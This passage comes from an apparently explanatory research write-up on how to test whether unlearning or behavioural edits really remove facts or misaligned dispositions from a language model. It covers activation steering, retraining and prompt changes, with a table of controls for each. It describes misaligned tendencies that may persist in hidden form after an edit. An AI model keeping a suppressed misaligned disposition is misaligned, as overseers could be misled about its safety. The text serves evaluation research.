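This is persuasive for the same reason as Deeb and Roger's test. The experimenters computed g without using the forgotten facts and subtracted the same g for every question, so the separate answers about each author had to come from the model's weights rather than from g.

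The percentages are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength and the number of layers by testing on the forgotten facts. They used the same settings for the control, a random vector, which recovered much less but might have done better with settings chosen for it. Steering a model trained without the two authors would be a useful second control. TOFU's answers are partly predictable, and this test would show how much of the score comes from plausible guesses.

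The same method is less conclusive for a disposition than for knowledge, because one vector can contain a single tendency, such as giving harmful answers, but not the answers to many unrelated questions. If adding such a vector makes an edited model misaligned, the misalignment may have come from the vector rather than the model's weights.

The control is to apply a push in the same direction to a model that was never misaligned. If the edited model needs a much smaller push to give misaligned answers, it was probably closer to the behaviour. If both models need a push of the same size, the result shows only that their later layers can turn this direction into misaligned answers, which an ordinary chat model may also be able to do.

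### What each test can establish

| Test | Control | If the behaviour returns | If it doesn't return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on some forgotten facts and test on independent ones | The original model and a model never taught the facts, both with the same retraining | The held-out facts were still in the weights | The facts may be gone, or this retraining may not have exposed them |
| Retrain on the data that taught the disposition | A model that never had the disposition, with the same retraining and any safety training used in the edit | A faster return than in the control indicates suppression; an equal one gives no sign of a leftover | The edit lasts, but added resistance may hide a leftover |
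| Train on unrelated data | The original model with the same training, after a check that the data don't contain the behaviour | A rate above the control's indicates suppression | Weak evidence of removal |
| Change the prompt | The same prompt given to a model without the disposition | A rate above the control's shows that the disposition remains under that condition | The disposition is absent only for the prompts tried |
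| Change the activations | A random push of the same size, and the same push in a model that never had the behaviour | Independent facts were still in the weights; a disposition probably remains if the edited model needs a smaller push than the control | That direction doesn't restore the behaviour, but another might |
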